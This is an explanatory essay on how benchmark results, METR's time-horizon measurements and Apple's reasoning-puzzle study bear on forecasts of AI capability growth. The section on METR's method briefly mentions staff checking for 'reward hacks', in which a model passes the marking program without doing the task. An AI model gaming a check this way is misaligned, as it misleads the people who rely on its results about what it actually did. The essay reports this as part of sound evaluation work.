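# How specific research results bear on forecasts of AI capability growth

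## From a research result to a forecast

A forecast of AI capability growth is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, or of when they will first be able to do a particular thing, such as every job that a person can do from a computer. Forecasters base these estimates on what researchers can observe now, including exam scores, the length of programming task that a model can finish, a theorem that a model proved, and how fast programmers work with and without an AI assistant. Much of this evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can now also write software and operate a computer.

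People who know this evidence well draw very different "timelines" from it, meaning beliefs about when such milestones will arrive. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) contrasts two extremes. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might be two or three years from surpassing almost everyone at almost everything, while economists such as William Nordhaus thought we might have more than a century left. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, gave his own median estimate for the full automation of remote work as about 20 years. Most of the underlying results are public, and the disagreement is largely over what they imply.

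### The chain of inference

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between measurements, evaluations and claims, which people often confuse, using the example of a system that correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The 75% score is a measurement. "Proficient at competition algebra" is an evaluation, which interprets the measurement. "Reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert" is a claim that goes far beyond both, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, and olympiad problems reveal very little about either. The claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook needs much less support, because the two kinds of problem share techniques and anyone can check by giving the system the textbook questions. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a claim needs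 more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. A poor test of "reasoning" can therefore still be good evidence for a narrower claim.

A forecast requires more inference than any of these claims. The full argument goes from an observed score to a claim about an ability, then to a trend over time, then to an effect in the world, and sometimes to a risk. Each step needs its own support, because evidence for one is usually the wrong kind of evidence for the next. For example, marking the twenty answers again can confirm the score, but it can't show that next year's model will do better or that any employer will use it.

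Inferring an ability from a score assumes that the test measures the ability its makers say it measures, which psychologists call construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested this assumption on 56 benchmarks and 53 models. If the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" were accurate, model rankings on two reasoning benchmarks should match each other better than they match rankings on a knowledge benchmark. Instead, correlations were as strong across labels as within them, and in some cases a shared design feature, such as the scoring format, went with a stronger correlation than a shared label did. This weakens forecasts that rely on a jump in "reasoning" scores in particular, but it has little effect on forecasts that rely on models improving at everything together.

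Forecasting from a trend requires several measurements made in the same way and a separate reason to expect the trend to continue. The best-known trend in the field is in the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The research non-profit METR estimates it for major models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the estimation does not use the models' release dates. The exponential growth appears when the estimates are plotted by date. They do not dispute the growth, but it describes past models, and extending it to future ones requires a further argument about what drives it.

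A forecast also depends on which trend the forecaster extends. Erdil observed that no benchmark captures the automation of remote work, and that the available substitutes give very different forecasts. He extended the chip maker Nvidia's geometric revenue growth until revenue matched his estimate of the world's wage bill for remote work, and got seven to eight years. Extending the trend in labour's share of the US economy gave a century or longer.

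Forecasting a model's effect on the world from a trend in scores also requires forecasting whether people will use the model, and for what. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. But they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a median forecast of $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public worry, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

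The step from forecasts to estimates of risk is the least tested. In 2022 a tournament gathered predictions from 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found almost no correlation between their accuracy on the 38 near-term questions with known answers and their estimates of long-term risks, including human extinction.

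Doubts about each step accumulate. A reader who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance of holding, provided that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, chance of holding. The conclusion may still be true for some other reason, so its probability can be higher than 41%.

### Replication, generalisation and representativeness

Replication means getting the same result again, from the same data or a new experiment. A result generalises if it also holds for models, tasks or conditions that weren't tested. A study is representative if its tasks and people resemble those the forecast is about.

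A result can replicate and generalise without representing the work in a forecast. In an invented example, a laboratory gives an AI model 40 faulty programs from an online course, and the model repairs 36. A second laboratory repeats the experiment and counts 35 repairs, so the result replicates. Other testers get similar results with six more models and with exercises in four more programming languages, so it also generalises. Somebody then forecasts that AI will soon maintain banks' payment software. But each exercise was a page long, contained one fault and came with a test that showed when the fault was fixed. Bank software runs to millions of lines, and the hard part is often finding out what it should do. Repeating the experiment more times would not make the exercises representative of that work.

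Real benchmarks have the same problem in subtler forms. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One of its examples is the AIME, a mathematics exam that bars calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it handles large numbers.

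In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the questions in the test are only a sample. When NIST analysed 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can therefore beat another on a test without being shown to be better at the subject. Few benchmark papers give readers a way to notice this, as Bean and colleagues found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

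A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Even small changes in the wording of a question can affect how a language model performs. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task in at least one set of conditions, but a failure may show only that the testers did not find the right ones. Forecasters also have to check whether the test conditions match the use in question, because a score that took a thousand attempts per problem is weak evidence about a product that makes only one.

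### How far a result should move a forecast

Probability theory has a rule for how much a finding should change a belief. It works in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against its rival before the finding, and the posterior odds are the same odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

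Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to fast AI progress over the coming years and 70% to slow progress. A laboratory then reports a result that had a probability of 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the posterior odds of fast progress are 3/7 × 4 = 12/7, which is a probability of 12/19, or about 63%.

The result might also be an artefact of the testing method rather than a reflection of the model's ability. One possible cause is contamination, where the model's training data contains test questions or answers. If there is a 50% chance of an artefact, and an artefact would produce this result half the time whether progress is fast or slow, the probability of seeing the result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 if progress is fast, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 if it is slow. The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.86, and the posterior falls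 to 44%, so the forecaster moves 14 percentage points instead of 33. A replication that rules out the artefact restores the ratio of 4.

Forecasters occasionally do this calculation in public. Paul Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) recorded a disagreement between Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, over whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. A gold would therefore favour Yudkowsky by a ratio of 2, or one bit (one doubling). No gold would favour Christiano by only 0.92 / 0.84, about 1.1, because both men thought failure likely. Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. In odds, that is a rise from 1/3 to 2/3, again a ratio of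 2. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025, and Christiano accepted that he had lost.

It is less clear how much credit Yudkowsky deserved. One commenter thought doubling his weight as a forecaster was far too much and proposed a factor nearer 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, because he did not think either man's view was particularly careful. Another commenter in effect applied the artefact discount, pointing out that the bet had compared a few hours' thought by each man, while the real question was whose model was right.

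People most often forget the ratio's denominator, the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is false. It helps to imagine the opposite finding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) did this when considering that some researchers at AI companies expect coding to be automated by 2029. If nobody at the companies expected this, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do is some evidence for it. It is weak evidence, because an AI company would probably employ some optimists even if progress were slow.

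When several findings are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so a forecast can depend heavily on which findings are cited. Suppose there are ten independent tests, each with a 60% chance of an impressive result if progress is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow. Six come out impressive and four do not. Each impressive result multiplies the odds of fast progress by 1.5 and each disappointing one divides them by 1.5, so the ten together give a ratio of 1.5², or 2.25, and raise a 30% prior to 49%. From the same prior, an enthusiast who cites only the six impressive results arrives at 83% and a sceptic who cites only the four disappointing ones arrives at 8%, even though both report the results they cite accurately.

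The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were nearly equally accurate over all the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament. The experts look better on the olympiad question alone, because they gave that result a probability of 8.6%, almost four times the superforecasters' 2.3%.

AI companies also choose which scores to announce, and guessing their motives is risky. According to Epoch AI, many respondents to the 2025 survey thought that companies would avoid reporting progress on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, for fear of scrutiny. The best score reached 82%, compared with a median forecast of 62%.

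Agreement between forecasting methods is strong evidence only if the methods could easily have disagreed. They can lack that independence even when nobody has selected anything. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures forecasters used three methods to estimate when automated coding would arrive. One forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, became somewhat more confident because the answers nearly agreed. But he had chosen the parameters for all three methods by judgement, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards views they already held.

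### The camps

One camp reads the findings as signs of rapid progress. Its best-known members are Kokotajlo and the others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. In this camp, the AI Futures Project calls the time-horizon trend flawed but still the best single piece of evidence on coding automation. Another camp thinks that test results overstate what models can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did. Others doubt that current measurements can settle the question. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading because they lack evidence of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues take the much milder view that flawed tests can support modest claims.

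Members of the first two camps met for two days in July 2025 to look for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and found none. In the essay that followed, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), both sides expect AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, possibly by 2027 or 2028. Another record score should therefore not change either side's view. If both sides gave that score a probability of 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a prior of 30% stays at 30%.

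Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about how useful an AI with high benchmark scores is. They expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least another 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller, and it treats some benchmarks of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. Both sides call for new metrics that would distinguish their two futures before either arrives, meaning metrics with a likelihood ratio well away from 1.

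A forecaster can therefore consistently expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still hold long timelines. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, is how well they think benchmarks track progress towards machines that could replace human workers. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected such machines before 2030 did tend to forecast higher scores than those who expected them later. The two groups turned out to be about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

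## Extrapolating a measured trend: METR's time horizons

Most benchmarks give a percentage, which stops being informative once the best models approach 100%. METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, so it has no such ceiling as long as METR can keep finding longer tasks. People outside the field can also understand the unit, and anyone can extend the trend on METR's chart of horizons by release date to estimate when a model might finish a month's work. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported in April 2026 that Wall Street investors were poring over the chart and AI companies were competing for the highest score on it.

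### From tasks to a horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its estimates, describes a procedure that begins with a suite of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are very short, 157 come from a larger collection called HCAST, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of demanding machine-learning research problems.

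METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, the geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. When METR has no usable timings for a task, often because nobody succeeded, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29%.

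Next, METR connects each AI model to a "scaffold", software that lets the model run commands and see the results, and adjusts this set-up on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the model on every task in the same suite, typically six times. Staff check suspicious passes for "reward hacks", in which a model satisfies the marking program without doing the assigned task.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's passes and failures. Alexander Barry gives the formula in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note that he wrote for METR in March 2026:

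p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the task's length in human time, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

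80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The ratio is roughly 10, which makes the slope β about 0.6. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. Its predicted success rate falls gradually, with no sharp drop at the horizon, from 82% on tasks that would take a person one hour to 50% at twelve hours and 40% at 24 hours.

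A twelve-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people twelve hours, but models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each task, so their times are comparable to those of a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee who already knew the project would often need much less time.

### The rate of growth

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, March 2025) introduced the method and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) recalculated the trend when it released Time Horizon 1.1. The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date used to fit the trend.

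| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | From 16 to 167 hours at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the old estimates for the earliest models | about 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | about 15 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 10 months |

The last column shows how this affects a forecast. METR considers 16 hours the longest horizon its 1.1 suite can measure reliably, and 167 hours is a month of full-time work. Going from 16 to 167 hours is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. Two forecasters who accept the same data and starting point can therefore disagree by a year about when AI will reach month-long tasks, because one fits the line from 2019 and the other from 2024.

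So far, the shorter doubling times have matched progress better. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, published by METR in January 2026, Kwa wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of about an hour on the newer suite. A seven-month doubling time would have put the best model a year later at a little over three hours, a quarter of the estimate for Opus 4.6. Anyone who relied on the original paper's long-run trend, which reached a one-month horizon in 2030, would have underestimated progress so far.

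Kwa argues that the slope matters much more than any single model's horizon, and the arithmetic supports this. If METR had overstated every horizon by a factor of two, each milestone would arrive one doubling time later, a delay of three to six and a half months at the rates in the table. Even a tenfold overstatement would delay them by less than two years at the slowest rate.

But the slope depends partly on METR's choices. Moving to the newer suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the trend since 2023 steeper and shortened the doubling time by a fifth, to 131 days, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty from the old ones. It also points out that the new doubling time is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days.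 This offers limited reassurance, because the interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might have produced, while the two suites share most of their tasks.

METR made its largest revision on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, although models did worse on work that needs judgement. The longer tasks matter for the forecast because the old suite had been running out of problems that the best models could not solve. If the exponential trend had depended on that shortage, it should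 have stopped being exponential once METR added harder problems.

### How far off a single estimate can be

Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the suite. The estimate was double the one for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether this apparent sudden acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

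Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. METR timed people on five of those 31. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Including more long tasks makes the time-horizon estimates more precise. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The newer suite, with about twice as many long tasks, gave 5 hours 20 minutes and lowered the upper limit to about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that by October 2026 METR's data file had the model at about 4.9 hours, with a range of 2.7 to 10.4. That range is less than half as wide as the first interval, though the central estimate barely changed.

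Part of that last change came from fixing a mistake. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, whose 50% point lies near the longest tasks in the suite, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. The mistake had therefore made growth look somewhat faster than it was.

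Barry then tested other choices that METR could reasonably have made. He found that a model's results on very easy tasks have a surprising effect on its headline figure. The standard curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a one-minute task, so when such failures occur, the fitted curve becomes flatter. When Barry edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

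Barry also checked for contamination, since about 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving those out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of its problems where Opus 4.5 never had, and on three others the success rate rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry therefore suspects that the scores are genuine and that the drop was so large because the sample is small. That seems right, but it is worrying that a handful of tasks can account for several hours of a twelve-hour horizon.

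The human timings are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest times on such a list are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, just as the top scorer in an exam is more likely to have been lucky than unlucky. To estimate the effect, he added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone. He has little confidence in the exact correction and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

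An analyst could thus have used METR's data to defend a time horizon of either 12 hours or 5 hours 20 minutes for the same model. Both estimates lie within the published interval. They differ by a little over one doubling, which at 131 days per doubling shifts the forecast date of any later milestone by about five months.

Some corrections raise the estimates. METR ignores failed human attempts, so it presumably underestimates the length of tasks that people fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis published under a pseudonym, found that counting those failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

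An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it shifts the whole trend line up or down and leaves its slope the same. The slope does change if the error is proportionally larger for longer tasks. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks really take an hour, but those it lists at 16 hours really take eight. A model series whose measured horizon doubled four times, from one hour to 16, would really have doubled it only three times, and a measured doubling time of 131 days should be 175.

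One reason to worry about such errors is that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Kwa credits this point to his colleague Tom Cunningham. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger programmers may also have attempted the harder tasks and finished sooner than the average professional would, which would make long tasks look too short and growth look too slow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

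### Does a doubling always mean the same thing?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They used item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of candidates together, based on which questions each candidate got right. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, then fitted a flexible curve linking difficulty to the time humans take.

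The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for a model than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

To check that the flexible curve was not just following noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. It was more accurate on all twelve of their measures than a version of METR's method that gives every model the same slope. Barry had found that this version predicted unseen results better than METR's standard method. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside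 METR's 95% intervals. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models.

The reanalysis supports the exponential growth. Its statistical model gives each AI a horizon and also an ability score, which isn't converted into minutes. When rescaled to fit on the same chart, the ability scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's horizons seem to be closer to a measure of ability than of task length, because METR drew a straight line through the flat region.

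This is somewhat reassuring for forecasters, since the steady rise does not depend on an awkward stretch of the time scale. But most people use the chart to estimate horizons in hours, and the relationship between ability and hours may not stay linear beyond the tasks tested. If week-long tasks are little harder for models than day-long ones, horizons will jump while ability grows at its usual pace. If they are much harder, horizons will stall even though ability is growing at that same pace. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship will hold for longer tasks.

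### Success half the time

One objection to the headline figure is that a 50% success rate is a low standard. Kwa agrees for work where errors are costly or hard to spot, some of which would need a success rate above 98% before it was worth automating. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix.

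However, a 50% success rate mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, rather than an even chance on every task. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. In 83% of cases, every run of a given model on a given task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A user who learns which tasks a model can do can therefore get far better than even odds, but running the model again will not help with most of the others.

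METR also publishes 80% horizons, but extending the same curve to 99% gives a nearly meaningless number. For Opus 4.6, the formula gives 12 hours × (1/99)^(1/0.6), or about 20 seconds. This result depends on very short tasks, where Barry showed that the curve fits badly. Kwa estimates that a proper measurement would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. A model that fails 1% of the time would fail only about three of those 300, barely enough to measure its failure rate. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, a perfect model would score 98% and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

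METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. This is weaker evidence than it appears because, as Kwa acknowledges, both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable parameters, so they are not fully independent, and better results on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon. For jobs where almost no mistakes are acceptable, the 50% trend shows that models are improving but not how fast they are approaching the required reliability.

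### Other kinds of work

METR has applied the method outside software and found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with time horizons of very different lengths. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, while those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. If the trends for software and visual computer use are parallel, with a doubling time of 131 days, visual computer use is about two to two and a half years behind. A forecaster would therefore have to specify which of these fields a forecast about "AI" covers.

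In some fields, a time horizon means little because the time a task takes a person hardly predicts whether a model can do it. METR found this with tasks that involve understanding video, and Mertens and colleagues found it with a broad range of labour-market tasks. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with models' success, even though price should be a fair guide to the hours a job takes. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. This result is harder to set aside than the others because it concerns software, where the method works best.

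Nathan Witkin, whose essay *Against the METR Graph* appeared in January 2026, doubts that the agreement between fields adds much support. In a discussion on Transformer, he argued that the other benchmarks share many of the flaws of METR's: many task lengths are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and the AI companies train hard for all of them. If he is right, several similar trends are little better evidence than one, since the same errors could have produced them all. The objection weakens claims about work in general more than it weakens the software trend, because METR timed people on most of its software tasks and keeps about 85% of the suite private, although companies can still train on tasks of the same type. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, goes further and contrasts the chart with records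 from inside OpenAI and Google, which show 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

### Beyond the longest tasks

Even perfect measurements of past time horizons would not determine future ones. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves fit about equally well and were similar over the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. METR had earlier compared curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so the absence of slowing so far is little evidence of when slowing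 might start.

There is also an argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. An AI that could do everything people can do would succeed on tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the curve must bend upwards before such an AI arrives, if it does. Kwa thinks this is a good argument but that it provides almost no guidance on timing. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing only the parameter that controls the bend can move the predicted arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

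The meaning of a very long horizon is unclear. All the tasks in METR's original work are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR had no tasks that involved repeated exchanges with a person, so its data can't be used to determine which interpretation is right.

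METR also cannot lengthen its tasks by joining short ones together. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. In a genuine month-long task, each step must depend on earlier ones, as when someone tracks down faults in a complex system where every repair exposes another fault. Timing one person on one such task takes a month of skilled work, and a reliable figure requires several people. Each time the best models' horizon doubles, each human timing needed to check it takes twice as much work.

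## Findings that models fail, and what they show about limits

Anyone who extends a trend like METR's has to assume that nothing will stop it. Sceptics often argue that something will, and they usually cite a task that models fail, especially one that looks easy. They reason that a model that can't solve a children's puzzle lacks some ability that more training of the same kind won't supply, so forecasts of human-level AI within a few years are wrong.

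The best-known recent case comes from Apple's June 2025 study *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues). It concerned "reasoning models", language models that write out a long passage of working before they answer.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple distrusted mathematics exams as evidence because models may have been trained on the questions. On the AIME, people did better in 2025 than in 2024 while models did worse, which suggests that the models' training data included some of the 2024 questions. The team therefore used four puzzles that it could make larger without changing the rules.

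In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player may move only one disk at a time and may not place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, two rows of n checkers swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

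The study compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and compared DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a program checked every move. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that language models read and produce) but could not run code.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help, and accuracy in both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping still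 collapsed at about the same size.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though they acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, forecast that nobody was going to "solve physics" with systems that can't solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks.

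### Which objections hold

The objection that the models ran out of tokens holds for only some of the failures. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit allows 12 or 13 disks at most. The first version of Apple's study included taller towers, and failures on those are not evidence about reasoning. But most of the models collapsed by eight or nine disks, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers above 12 disks and reported that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40.

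Lawsen accepted that the collapse comes well before the limit but argued that the models were choosing to stop, since some replies broke off after stating that the pattern continued. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, quoted in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* (Dubach, 2025), likewise found that models often declined to start a puzzle that needed hundreds of steps. This behavior could explain the short answers and the shrinking amount of working, but not an illegal move at move 40.

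The objection to River Crossing is stronger. With the three-person boat that the paper specified for larger puzzles, six or more pairs cannot cross, so models that failed at those sizes had been given an impossible task. In its revision, Apple also dropped these puzzles and replied that the models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

Lawsen, who worked on AI policy at the funder Open Philanthropy, had Anthropic's Claude Opus write most of the rebuttal and listed it as first author. After the paper went viral, Lawsen explained that it was a joke full of errors, The Decoder reported. Lawsen also described hearing from a researcher that conference reviewers regularly receive serious submissions of about the same quality (quoted in Kellogg, 2025). The trade site RCR Wireless had mistakenly credited the paper to Anthropic and had to correct its article, *Anthropic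 fires back*. Shin (2025) made the same mistake in a journal club write-up five months later, in November.

Whether Lawsen was joking doesn't affect whether six pairs can cross in a boat for three, though *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, by Marcus, counted the joke in Apple's favour. The rebuttal's important error was in its token calculation. The first version assumed that a model had to repeat the whole list of moves at every step, which put the limit at six or seven disks, almost exactly where accuracy began to collapse. The corrected limit is 12 or 13 disks, so the rebuttal can no longer use that match as its neatest evidence.

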